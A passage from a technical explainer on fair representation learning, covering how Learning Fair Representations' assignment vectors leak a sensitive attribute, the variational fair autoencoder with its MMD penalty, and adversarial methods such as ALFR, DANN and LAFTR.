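With 20 features, there would be 23 clusters for every person in the Adult dataset. Most would be empty, so the bank could not learn a repayment rate for them. With 30 clusters, a label can fully preserve only four such features.

Real columns are correlated, so many combinations are rare and fewer clusters may be enough. The number needed also depends on the task. A bank that wants one yes/no prediction needs at most one bit, which two well-placed clusters could in principle supply. If five banks used the same code to predict five independent yes/no outcomes, they would need 32 clusters. Limited capacity did not visibly hurt LFR on Adult, where the only target was income. Louizos and colleagues ran it there with 50 prototypes, and it predicted income more accurately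 than their own distributed codes. However, those predictions used the whole assignment vector, so they do not test how much a single cluster label can carry.

### The case for distributed codes

In 1986, long before work on fair representations, Hinton and colleagues pointed out that an on/off unit conveys one bit if it is on half the time and much less if it is rarely on. In a localised code with 30 equally common clusters, each unit is on for one person in 30 and conveys about 0.2 bits.

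They also compared two ways of recording the position of a point in a space with k dimensions. The local way divides the space into small separate zones and gives each zone a unit. Accuracy grows only with the kth root of the number of units. In three dimensions, 1,000 units give ten steps in each direction, and doubling the accuracy takes 8,000 units. The distributed way, coarse coding, uses large overlapping zones and describes a point's position by the set of zones that contain it. Accuracy is proportional to n rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units and r is the radius of the zones, so doubling the number of units doubles the accuracy. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32, because each zone's boundary crosses many more of the other boundaries.

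Coarse coding fails when the same units must represent many points at once, but this doesn't affect a code that describes one applicant at a time. It also suits only tasks in which neighbouring points should have similar effects. If a lending rule changes abruptly at a certain age, large overlapping zones make the rule harder to learn.

Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* uses the example of a big yellow Volkswagen. A localised code needs a unit for that exact combination, while a distributed code can reuse its units for "big", "yellow" and "Volkswagen". Hinton calls localised codes very inefficient for data made of parts that combine in this way, but easy to understand and learn. Being easy to understand helps when a bureau has to show a regulator how often members of each group are assigned to each cluster.

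*Representation Learning*, which made the same case for distributed codes by counting regions per parameter, adds that soft clusters are "only slightly better" than hard ones. It also describes multi-clustering, a middle course that runs several clusterings in parallel. Three clusterings with ten clusters each use 30 units and can produce 1,000 different codes, whereas a single clustering with 30 units can produce only 30.

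Montúfar and Morton (2012), in *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?*, compared mixture models, a probabilistic form of clustering, with restricted Boltzmann machines, networks in which m hidden on/off units together describe n visible ones. They proved that if m is at most three-quarters of n, a mixture needs 2ᵐ components to reproduce every distribution that the network can produce. With 100 visible units and 10 hidden ones, the network has 1,110 parameters, while the mixture needs 1,024 components and 103,423 parameters.

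The advantage has conditions. Montúfar and Morton also show that a Boltzmann machine cannot in general reproduce every mixture with the same number of parameters. The hidden units cannot always produce every combination of states. Each unit splits the input space along a flat boundary, so ten units divide the input space of a two-column dataset into at most 56 regions, and all 1,024 combinations are possible only with ten or more columns.

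These results concern how many regions or distributions a model can represent with a given number of parameters. They do not limit what someone could infer about a person from the exact numbers in M.

### What the whole vector reveals

K prototypes divide applicants into K regions according to which prototype is nearest, but the probabilities in M also vary within each region. Suppose both groups share the same column weights α. Dividing one entry of M by another cancels the softmax's denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves a difference of two distances:

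log(Mⱼ/Mₖ) = d(x, vₖ) − d(x, vⱼ)
= Σᵢ αᵢ [(xᵢ − vₖᵢ)² − (xᵢ − vⱼᵢ)²]
= Σᵢ 2αᵢ(vⱼᵢ − vₖᵢ) xᵢ + Σᵢ αᵢ(vₖᵢ² − vⱼᵢ²).

The squares xᵢ² cancel because they appear in both distances. This leaves a weighted sum of the applicant's columns plus a constant, which is a linear measurement of the record. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) uses the same expansion to show that a classifier based on squared distances to prototypes is a linear model. In their lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification* (2019), Pitassi and Zemel, two of LFR's inventors, write the LFR encoder directly as a softmax of linear scores.

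Comparing every other prototype with the first gives K − 1 such ratios, which determine all the others. M therefore reveals up to K − 1 linear measurements of the person, or fewer if some prototypes give redundant measurements, for instance because they lie on the same straight line.

In the worked example, with prototypes at 0 and 2 and a column weight of 1, the formula becomes log(M₁/M₂) = 4 − 4x. Applicant 3 has the vector (0.881, 0.119), whose log-ratio is 2, so the bank recovers the applicant's savings exactly, as x = 0.5. LFR reconstructed the savings as 0.238 because it can only average the prototypes. The reconstruction error Lx therefore overstates how much information the vector has lost.

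If K − 1 is at least the number of columns and no measurement is redundant, the bank can solve for the whole record. K is usually too small for that. Lahoti and colleagues used at most 30 prototypes, but they counted 101 columns in Census Income and 67 in German credit after giving every category its own column. However, yes/no columns need fewer measurements than continuous ones. For example, if a measurement gives three yes/no columns the weights 1, 2 and 4, a total of 5 can only mean that the first and third are "yes".

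The number of bits M carries thus depends on how many decimals the bureau releases. Hinton and colleagues warned that a unit with unlimited precision could hold infinite information. With two prototypes and entries rounded to two decimals, M has 101 possible values and so carries at most 6.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for the label.

A bank that applies a linear formula to M gets little of this, because its score is an average of K fixed values, which cannot undo the softmax. The capacity objection therefore still largely applies to linear users, but it applies much less to a bank that takes logarithms of M or trains a neural network on it.

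### Equal averages, different distributions

The detail that makes M useful can also reveal S. Louizos and colleagues sketched a case in which the entries of M are always 0 or 1 in one group and always somewhere in between in the other. Here it is with two prototypes:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors M | half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | all (0.5, 0.5) |
| Average of M | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
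| First entry above 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| Either entry above 0.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampled label is cluster 1 | 50% | 50% |

The averages agree, so Lz is zero, but the bank can still tell an applicant's group from the vector. If the bank approves everyone whose first entry is above 0.6, it accepts half of group 0 and nobody from group 1. If it approves everyone with either entry above 0.6, the gap between the groups' approval rates is 100 percentage points. Louizos and colleagues attribute this to higher-order moments, which are properties of a distribution beyond its average. Here, the variance of the first entry is 0.25 in group 0 and zero in group 1.

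A softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but it can get close. With prototypes at 0 and 2, applicants with savings of −1 and 3 get first entries of 0.9997 and 0.0003, while an applicant with savings of 1 gets 0.5. The leak therefore arises when one group has extreme values in a column and the other has values in the middle.

Lz can also be small simply because all the vectors are nearly alike. Take the four applicants again and reduce the column weight from 1 to 0.001:

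| Applicant | S | Savings | First entry of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4990 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5000 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5010 |

Lz falls from 1.34 to 0.0025, but the log-ratios, though a thousand times smaller, are still linear in savings. A bank that approves everyone with a first entry above 0.5 accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0. A large enough coefficient on the prediction term Ly would push training away from weights this small, since nearly identical vectors give nearly identical scores. Rounding M to two decimals would also remove this leak, though not the one in the previous table.

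Nearly uniform vectors occur in practice, as with the face photographs in *The Prototype Fairness Illusion*. Moving the prototypes into the latent space of a convolutional network, which is designed for images, raised accuracy on the target to 92%, but S could still be predicted with about 93% accuracy at every setting tried.

The separate column weights of the 2013 method can add a leak of their own. Suppose savings are the only column, the prototypes are at 0, 1 and 2, and the weight α is 1 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. For every applicant,

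M₂² / (M₁M₃) = exp(2α),

because the savings x cancel out. The bank can compute this number from the vector, and it is 7.4 for everyone in group 0 and 54.6 for everyone in group 1. The groups could have exactly the same savings, so that the records without S contained no information about it, and the encoder would still have written S into the code. An exact formula of this kind generally requires at least two more prototypes than columns, so it does not carry over to 30 prototypes and 101 columns. Shared weights remove the problem, at the price of the flexibility that Zemel and colleagues wanted for groups in which different qualities matter.

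### Releasing a label instead

None of these leaks affects a representation that consists of one sampled cluster label. In the two-prototype table, cluster 1 is sampled for half of each group, so the label carries no information about S. In the example with the tiny column weight, any classifier that uses the label has a gap of at most half of Lz, or about 0.1 percentage points, compared with 100 points for a classifier that uses M.

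The protection holds for only one draw per person. Suppose the bureau makes a fresh draw whenever the bank asks about an applicant, using the vectors from the two-prototype table. Two labels for the same person always match in group 0 but match only half the time in group 1. If the bank approves applicants whose labels match, the gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points. With five draws, all the labels match for only 6% of group 1, and the gap is 94 points. As the number of draws grows, the label frequencies approach M. The bureau therefore has to draw once, store the label and return it every time.

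Sampling can also give two applicants with identical records different labels, so the bank may approve one and reject the other purely by chance. Dwork and colleagues accepted the same kind of randomness when they drew each visitor's group from a distribution. In their distributed method, Louizos and colleagues also made predictions from a random sample of the code instead of its mean, because they found that the extra noise helped hide S.

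Users of LFR tend to work with the vector, as Zemel and colleagues did in their experiments. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn also returns the softmax values. Its encoder takes only X as input for a new applicant, so it uses the same column weights for everyone. With the default of two prototypes, M₁ is the logistic function of one linear score, the same form as the output of a logistic regression. The documentation describes the fairness term as an approximation of the demographic parity difference. That description is reasonable for average scores but not for decisions made with a cut-off.

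### Why the linear test misses the leak

The linear predictor of S that Zemel and colleagues tried was ŝₙ = Σₖ Mₙₖ uₖ, with one learned weight uₖ per prototype. They scored it by

sAcc = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |sₙ − ŝₙ|.

On all three datasets the score moved well towards 0.5, which they took as the level of random guessing. But equal average assignments force this result.

If the groups are equally large and Lz is zero, the algebra that equalises the scores for Y also makes the average of ŝ the same number c in both groups. Each error is at least ŝ in group 0, where s = 0, and at least 1 − ŝ in group 1, so the average errors are at least c and 1 − c. The overall average error is therefore at least ½c + ½(1 − c) = ½, and sAcc cannot exceed 0.5 for any choice of weights. If the groups are unequal, say 70% and 30%, the ceiling is 0.7, the accuracy of guessing the larger group for everybody.

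So the test measures the same thing as Lz. It can show that the averages stayed balanced on new data, which is worth checking, but it cannot detect any other difference between the groups. For the two-prototype table, the test gives at most 0.5, even though a probe can identify every applicant's group by checking whether the first entry is close to 0.5.

Ordinary logistic regression on M also fails to detect the leak. Training can start with zero weights and an intercept that gives everyone a probability of belonging to group 1 equal to that group's share of the population. The slope of the log loss along each weight is then proportional to m₁(k) − m₀(k), which is zero for every prototype. Because the loss is convex, this starting point is already a minimum, so the weights stay at zero. Only a nonlinear probe can detect the leak. When Louizos and colleagues tried a random forest, which combines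 many decision trees, it could still predict S from LFR's codes on Adult.

### More prototypes

Increasing K raises the limits on both the label and the vector, but at very different rates:

| K | Where researchers or toolkits use it | Most bits in a label | Most linear measurements in M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fairlearn default | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | AIF360 default | 2.3 | 4 |
| 10 | smallest setting in 2013 | 3.3 | 9 |
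| 30 | largest setting in 2013 | 4.9 | 29 |
| 50 | baseline of Louizos and colleagues | 5.6 | 49 |

Going from 10 to 30 prototypes adds 1.6 bits to the most information a cluster label can carry, but it adds 20 possible measurements to the assignment vector. This is consistent with Zemel and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved and fairness worsened as the number of prototypes, K, grew. It doesn't establish the cause, because a larger K also gives the optimiser more averages to balance and more parameters to overfit. Later experiments add little evidence, since Lahoti and colleagues searched over the same three values of K without reporting separate results for each, and Louizos and colleagues used only one value. AIF360 defaults to five prototypes but also sets the fairness weight to 50, five times the largest that Zemel and colleagues tried, so results from its defaults don't show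 the effect of K alone.

### The step to distributed codes

LFR's inventors did not regard clusters as the ideal form of code. In their lecture, Pitassi and Zemel describe an initial formulation that trained the encoder against an adversary that predicted S. This was unstable, and they present the discrete code as a "simple tractable formulation" of the same aim. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues called for distributed codes, which they hoped would provide a richer space for classification and for transfer to new tasks while keeping fairness.

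Fairness is harder to ensure in that richer space, because balancing each unit separately is not enough. Suppose a code has two on/off units. In group 0, the units are both on or both off, equally often. In group 1, exactly one unit is on, and it is equally often the first or the second. Each unit is on for half of each group, yet a bank can identify everyone's group by checking whether the units match. The same can happen with multi-clustering, even if every clustering is perfectly balanced on its own.

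The producer therefore has to balance combinations of unit values between the two groups, and even ten on/off units have 1,024 combinations, more than the 1,000 people in the German credit dataset. Instead of counting people per code, Louizos and colleagues compared samples of codes from the two groups using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that reflects differences in the whole distribution as well as in the averages.

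## How the variational fair autoencoder works

Louizos and colleagues built the variational fair autoencoder (VFAE) on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a noisy, distributed code and then tries to rebuild the record from it. To hide S, they gave S to the part of the network that rebuilds the record and penalised differences between the two groups' codes, measured by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They also added a second layer so that the code would keep the information that predicts Y.

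### A code with noise in it

An ordinary autoencoder pairs an encoder with a decoder, a second network that turns the code z back into a guess at the record x. Kingma and Welling made the code random in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). For each unit of the code, their encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the unit's value is drawn from the normal distribution with those parameters. The decoder takes the sampled code and outputs probabilities for the values in each column. Training scores the decoder by the probability it gave to the true record.

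This design is based on the assumption that each person's code z is drawn from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior, which is standard normal for every unit. The record x is then drawn from p(x | z), which the decoder computes. Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability of the real records, but p(x) is an average over every possible code. With 50 units, even a grid of ten values per unit has 10⁵⁰ codes, which is too many to sum over.

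Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that is never larger than log p(x). For every code z,

p(x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(z | x),

where p(z | x) is the true distribution of the codes that could have produced x. Taking logarithms and averaging over codes drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z | x) gives

log p(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The last term is too hard to compute, but it is never negative, so the first two terms together are a lower bound on log p(x). *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that raising this bound both improves the model of the data and brings the encoder closer to the true distribution of codes.

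The first term of the bound rewards accurate reconstruction. The second subtracts a charge for every unit whose distribution differs from the prior. For one unit the charge is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

| Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 4.11 |

A unit with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for everyone incurs no penalty and carries no information. The penalty grows without limit as the standard deviation σ approaches zero. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that this stops the encoder from becoming a deterministic function and the network from becoming an ordinary autoencoder. The noise also limits how much information a continuous unit can carry, which would otherwise be unlimited. If the means are normally distributed across people with variance 0.75, and σ is 0.5 for everyone, the unit carries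 exactly one bit.

Training requires calculating how the bound changes when μ or σ changes slightly, and drawing z at random interferes with that calculation. Kingma and Welling solve this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise that does not depend on the network. For a given ε, raising μ by 0.01 raises z by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 changes z by 0.01ε, so backpropagation works as usual. In their experiments, one draw per record was enough as long as each training step used about 100 records.

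### Giving S to the decoder

In the first change by Louizos and colleagues, the record comes from p(x | z, S), so the decoder receives S as well as the code. The prior for z does not depend on S, which makes the two independent in the model. The bound becomes

log p(x | S) ≥ E[log p(x | z, S)] − KL(q(z | x, S) ‖ p(z)).

Suppose a unit records only the applicant's sex, with mean +1 for one group, −1 for the other and σ = 1 for both. According to the table, its penalty is 0.50 per person. In a plain variational autoencoder, better reconstruction may outweigh this penalty, because the applicant's sex helps predict columns such as marital status. If the decoder already receives S, the unit does not improve the reconstruction, and training can raise the bound by 0.50 per person by moving both means to zero.

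The encoder also receives S, so it can subtract the group's influence from other columns. Suppose savings average 3 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, with the same spread around each average. The encoder can record how far each applicant's savings are above or below their group's average, and the decoder can add the average back. The codes then have the same distribution in both groups, and the reconstruction loses no detail. However, if an applicant from each group has savings of 2, they get different codes, because the one in group 0 is below their group's average and the one in group 1 is above theirs.

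This design also requires the bureau to know S for every new applicant, as LFR's separate column weights did. *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder* (2018), which extends the method, points out this assumption.

### Adding the outcome

So far the network has not used Y. Louizos and colleagues warn that if S and Y are correlated, a code trained this way may be random or degenerate with respect to Y. Removing S then removes some of the information that predicts Y, and nothing in the bound favours keeping the rest, since the reconstruction term gives no extra weight to columns that help predict Y.

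Their remedy is a second layer of latent variables, meaning variables that the model uses but that do not appear in the data. The code is now z₁, and it has two sources of its own: the outcome Y, and a second code z₂ for everything in z₁ that Y does not explain. The model generates a record in three steps:

1. Draw Y from a fixed distribution and z₂ from a standard normal prior.
2. Draw z₁ from a normal distribution whose mean and spread a network computes from z₂ and Y.
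3. Draw x from a distribution that the decoder computes from z₁ and S.

The encoder works in the opposite direction. It computes z₁ from x and S, predicts Y from z₁ with a logistic regression, and computes z₂ from z₁ and Y. The bureau would release z₁ and use z₂ only in training.

For a record with a known outcome y, the bound is, apart from a constant,

E[log p(x | z₁, S)] − E[KL(q(z₂ | z₁, y) ‖ p(z₂))] + E[log p(z₁ | z₂, y) − log q(z₁ | x, S)].

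The first term measures reconstruction, and the second is the penalty on z₂. The third replaces the earlier penalty on z₁. It compares the encoder's distribution with one that depends on y, so applicants who repay and applicants who don't can have codes in different parts of the latent space.

Like LFR, the network can learn from records without a known outcome, because it imputes the missing outcome from its own prediction. Suppose the logistic regression gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying. Training computes the terms that contain y twice, once as if the applicant had repaid and once as if not, and averages the results with weights 0.7 and 0.3. A further divergence term keeps the predicted probabilities close to the fixed distribution of Y.

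The bound for records with known outcomes doesn't contain the logistic regression, so maximising that bound alone would not train the regression on the true labels. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a term, with weight α, that measures how well the regression predicts those labels. The printed formula adds the negative log-probability of the true label to a quantity that training maximises, which would reward wrong predictions. The sign is presumably a mistake, and the term should be α log q(y | z₁).

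The two-layer design comes from *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2014), which first trains a variational autoencoder on the records and then trains a second model, with labels, on the autoencoder's codes. Louizos and colleagues train both layers at once, because a first layer trained alone could discard the information about Y before the second layer could use it.

### Why the groups' codes can still differ

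The model assumes that z₁ and S are independent, but the encoder produces the actual codes, and nothing forces their distributions to match across groups. The one-layer version does encourage a match to some extent. Its KL term, averaged over the people in one group, is exactly the sum of two parts: the information that the codes carry about the individual records, and the divergence between the group's overall distribution of codes and the prior. If the second part were zero in both groups, both distributions would equal the prior, and the representation would be invariant. But training only minimises the total of the KL term and the reconstruction error, so the groups' distributions can still differ if the difference improves the reconstruction enough.

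The second layer makes the problem worse because the model assumes that Y is independent of S, which is false whenever the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay, and one unit of z₁ is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around +1 for people who repay and around −1 for those who don't. Within each outcome, the two groups have the same distribution of codes. But group 0 has more people around +1, so the total variation distance between the groups is about 0.14. A bank using this code could therefore approve the two groups at rates about 14 percentage points apart. If the code separated the two outcomes perfectly, the gap could reach 20 points.

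Louizos and colleagues identify this correlation between S and Y as a route by which S can leak into the code. To close it, they subtract a penalty from the bound:

objective = bound + label term − β MMD²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and MMD² measures the difference between the two groups' distributions of z₁.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two codes are. The Gaussian kernel,

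k(a, b) = exp(−γ ‖a − b‖²),

is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if γ is large. Given N₀ codes z from group 0 and N₁ codes z′ from group 1, the squared MMD is

MMD² = (1/N₀²) Σₙ Σₘ k(zₙ, zₘ) + (1/N₁²) Σₙ Σₘ k(z′ₙ, z′ₘ) − (2/(N₀N₁)) Σₙ Σₘ k(zₙ, z′ₘ).

This is the average similarity within group 0, plus the average similarity within group 1, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, people are as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the terms cancel.

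The leak that LFR's fairness term missed is a convenient test. The first entry of M was 1 for half of group 0 and 0 for the other half, and 0.5 for everyone in group 1. With γ = 1, the kernel is exp(−(a − b)²), and the averages are as follows:

| Pairs | Calculation | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Within group 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × exp(−1) | 0.684 |
| Within group 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Between the groups | exp(−0.25) | 0.779 |

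So MMD² = 0.684 + 1.000 − 2 × 0.779, or about 0.126, although both groups have a mean of 0.5. With the kernel k(a, b) = ab instead, each of the three averages is 0.25 and MMD² is zero, because this kernel compares only the means, as LFR's term did. The Gaussian kernel is universal, so with unlimited data its MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) also defines MMD as the largest difference between the groups' averages that any function from a certain class can produce. The kernel determines the class, which for the Gaussian kernel contains only smooth functions of limited size. Total variation distance has a similar definition but allows any yes/no rule, however abrupt, so a small MMD does not guarantee a small gap. If every code in group 0 is 0 and every code in group 1 is 0.05, MMD² is only 0.005, but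 a bank can separate the groups perfectly with a cut-off at 0.025.

The formula above includes each code's similarity to itself, which is always 1, so with small samples the result is above zero even when the groups do not differ. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the unbiased version, which leaves out these self-comparisons. For the leak, with 50 people in each group, the unbiased version gives 0.120 instead of 0.126.

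The choice of γ matters much more. If 50 units vary independently with variance 1, the squared distance between two people's codes is about 100 on average. With γ = 1, practically every similarity between different people would be zero, and the penalty could hardly detect any difference between the groups. With γ = 0.01, the average similarity is about 0.38, which is large enough for the penalty to compare the groups. Louizos and colleagues don't report the value they used.

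For more than two groups, the variational fair autoencoder compares each group's codes with those of the whole population and adds up the penalties. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a later variational autoencoder that disentangles information about several sensitive attributes.

### The shortcut with random features

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of codes. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, had found a way to avoid comparing pairs. They turn each point into a list of random features, chosen so that multiplying two people's lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives approximately the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, one such feature is

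√(2/D) cos(√(2γ) w·z + b),

where D is the number of features, w is a vector of random draws from a standard normal distribution and b is a random number between 0 and 2π. MMD² is then approximately the squared distance between the groups' average lists. Louizos and colleagues used 500 features.

The leak shows why comparing averages is now enough. Let t be the random number that multiplies the first entry of M inside the cosine. Leaving out the constant in front, the feature's average is cos(t/2 + b) in group 1 and cos(t/2) × cos(t/2 + b) in group 0. These averages differ for almost every draw of t and b, even though the entries have equal averages in the two groups. Averaged over all possible draws, the squared difference is again 0.126.

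The paper's formula has the factor √(2/γ) inside the cosine instead of √(2γ). This factor matches the paper's kernel only if γ = 1, so anyone reimplementing the method should check which one their code uses.

Louizos and colleagues describe the shortcut as fairly accurate and typically much faster than the full penalty. The speedup should be largest for large batches. They trained on batches of 100 records, for which the full penalty compares 10,000 pairs and the shortcut computes 50,000 cosines (500 features for each record), so the shortcut does not obviously save work at that size.

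### Why predictions use a sampled code

After training, the bureau could release either the mean μ of each applicant's code or a random draw from the code's distribution. Louizos and colleagues used a random draw because it adds noise.

If the codes at 0 and 0.05 become the means and the noise has σ = 1, the draws from the two groups overlap almost completely, and the largest possible gap falls from 100 percentage points to 2.

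Another reason to avoid the means is that the MMD penalty compares draws. Suppose one unit has mean 0 and σ = 1 for everyone in group 0. In group 1, σ is 0.5 and the means follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.75. The draws in group 1 then have variance 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so they have the same distribution as the draws in group 0, and the MMD is zero. But a bank that received the means could identify everyone in group 0, because their means are all exactly 0.

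As with LFR's cluster labels, the bureau should draw each applicant's code once and store it. In the example with means of 0 and 0.05, a bank that averaged 100 fresh draws per applicant could raise the gap from 2 points to about 20.

### The comparison with LFR

Louizos and colleagues tested the method on Adult, German credit and Heritage Health, using the same training and test records as Zemel and colleagues. They converted every column to yes/no values. Each encoder and decoder was a small network with one hidden layer of 60 to 300 units. z₁ had 50 units, or 30 on German credit. They chose the strength of the MMD penalty on validation data.

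"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" compares the VFAE with the original records, LFR with 50 prototypes, and a version of the VFAE without the MMD penalty, called the VAE. It tests for leakage by training a logistic regression and a random forest to predict S from the code.

Louizos and colleagues probably swapped the sensitive attributes by mistake when they wrote that S is sex for German credit and age for Adult. In their charts, the scale for the accuracy of predicting S on German credit starts at 0.78. About 81% of the borrowers are over 25, the usual dividing line for age, so always guessing the larger group would give an accuracy within that scale. With the usual coding of sex, the same strategy would be right for only about 69%, which is below the scale's starting point. The passage that names the attributes also describes Adult's target as money in an account, when it is income.

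The results appear as bar charts with a short commentary:

| Dataset | Accuracy on Y | Discrimination | Predicting S from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | LFR best | LFR lowest; VFAE well below VAE | Random forest succeeds on LFR; VFAE hides S best |
| German credit | VAE and VFAE similar | LFR above VAE and VFAE; VFAE below VAE | All methods appear to hide S |
| Heritage Health | Every method seems to predict "no" for everyone | Uninformative | Both probes succeed on VAE; only the random forest on LFR and VFAE |

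On Adult, a bank that used LFR's own classifier would have had both the most accurate and the least discriminatory predictions. But a user could learn less about S from the VFAE's code, which matters more for a bureau that doesn't know what its customers will do with the data. Louizos and colleagues say that in this setting they put invariance and low discrimination ahead of accuracy.

The leakage test was not quite even, however, because the VFAE's codes were random draws, while LFR's were presumably the full assignment vectors, with no noise. The random forest would have learned much less about S from a sampled cluster label, though sampling would also have lowered LFR's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the full vector leaks information about S on Adult, as the theory predicts, but not that a distributed code hides S better than a cluster label does.

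The evidence for the MMD penalty is stronger, because the penalty is the only difference between the VAE and the VFAE. Adding it reduced discrimination considerably on Adult and somewhat on German credit, where accuracy stayed about the same. On Heritage Health, it removed the information that the logistic regression had detected, but not everything that the random forest could detect.

Louizos and colleagues also plotted the Adult codes in two dimensions. Men and women were easy to tell apart in the original records and in codes from a network with neither S as an input nor the MMD penalty. When the network had both, the two groups were practically indistinguishable. These plots are weaker evidence than a probe because reducing 50 units to two dimensions can hide differences that a classifier would find.

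### Faces and product reviews

The same method can remove any known influence on the data, not just a sensitive attribute. Louizos and colleagues applied it to the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains photographs of 38 people lit from different directions. They sorted the lighting directions into five groups and used the group as S and the person's identity as Y.

| Code | Lighting, random forest | Lighting, logistic regression | Identity |
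|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.2% | 96.1% | 78% |
| VFAE | 43.5% | 56.5% | 84.6% |

Accuracy in predicting the lighting fell from about 96% to about 50%, while accuracy in recognising the person rose from 78% to about 85%. An earlier neural network with an MMD penalty had recognised the person 82% of the time. A good deal of information about the lighting still remained, since guessing would be right only 20% of the time if the five directions are equally common.

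Removing S improved the predictions here because the direction of the light is unrelated to who is in the picture. In lending, S and Y are usually correlated, so this result is no reason to expect that hiding ethnicity would make predictions of repayment more accurate.

The other test used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, with the product category as S. The network learned to recognise positive reviews from labelled examples in one category, then classified reviews in another category for which it saw no labels. The four categories give 12 such tasks. During training, the network imputed the missing outcomes.

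Louizos and colleagues compared the VFAE with the Domain Adversarial Neural Network (DANN), which trains its encoder to prevent a second network from predicting the category. The VFAE was more accurate on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its largest lead was on the transfer from books to electronics, with 79.2% against 73.3%. On the other three tasks, DANN led by at most 0.7 percentage points. The researchers took DANN's figures from its own paper instead of running it again.

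"The Variational Fair Autoencoder" describes the accuracy of predicting the category from the VFAE's codes as close to chance (50%). The random forest scored between 53.3% and 56.2%, and the logistic regression between 56.2% and 59.9%. The logistic regression, the simpler probe, did better on all 12 tasks, so a random forest alone would have understated how much the codes reveal about the category. By the formula that links probe accuracy to gaps in treatment, 59.9% means that a classifier on these codes can treat the two categories differently by about 20 percentage points. Even the logistic regression's lowest score, 56.2%, corresponds to 12 points.

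Louizos and colleagues compared the VFAE's leakage with DANN's using the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is a probe's error rate. When the groups are equally large, this distance is twice the gap that the probe itself achieves, so it is about 0.4 for the highest of these scores. The VFAE's values were lower overall than DANN's, but some of the difference may come from the probes, which were a logistic regression for the VFAE and a linear support vector machine for DANN.

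## Adversaries, information bounds and invertible networks

The MMD penalty compares the groups' codes with a kernel chosen in advance. DANN, the baseline in Louizos and colleagues' tests, instead learns the comparison by training its encoder against a second network, the adversary, which predicts the group. Two other approaches need no adversary. One limits the mutual information between the code and S, and the other builds the encoder from invertible functions, so the producer can calculate how common each code is in each group.

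### Training against an adversary

Edwards and Storkey brought adversaries to fair representations in 2015. Their method, ALFR, has four networks: an encoder, a decoder that rebuilds the record, a predictor of Y, and an adversary h that estimates the probability that S = 1. The loss is

L = αC + βD + γE,

where C is the squared error of the reconstruction, E is the log loss on Y, and

D = average of [S log h(Z) + (1 − S) log(1 − h(Z))].

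D is the adversary's log loss with the sign reversed, so it is high when the adversary predicts S well. The adversary's weights should maximise L, and the weights of the other three networks should minimise it:

min over encoder, decoder and predictor, max over adversary, of L.

A constant code would make D as small as possible, so only C and E keep the code useful.

Ideally, one would retrain the adversary completely after every change to the encoder, but this would take far too long. Edwards and Storkey instead alternate between updating the adversary on one batch of records and updating the other three networks on the next. They describe this as a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence. The encoder's gradients are weak if the adversary is too good and uninformative if it is too poor. They sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing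 the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%.

DANN combines the two updates with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves the code unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient during backpropagation. A single pass then trains the adversary to predict S better and the encoder to make S harder to predict.

Edwards and Storkey compared ALFR with LFR on Adult and on hospital records of diabetes patients. They tried 100 random settings of each method on five splits of the data and chose the settings that maximised accuracy minus t times discrimination, for values of t from 0 to 3. ALFR scored significantly higher for most values of t on both datasets.

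### LAFTR and one update by hand

Madras and colleagues kept the four networks but gave the adversary a different objective:

A(h) = (average of h(Z) in group 1) − (average of h(Z) in group 0).

The method is called LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. If h outputs only 0 or 1, A(h) is the gap a bank would produce by using the adversary as its lending rule. Outputs between 0 and 1 count as probabilities, so A(h) is then the gap of a randomised rule. For the best possible adversary, A(h) equals the total variation distance, which no bank's gap can exceed.

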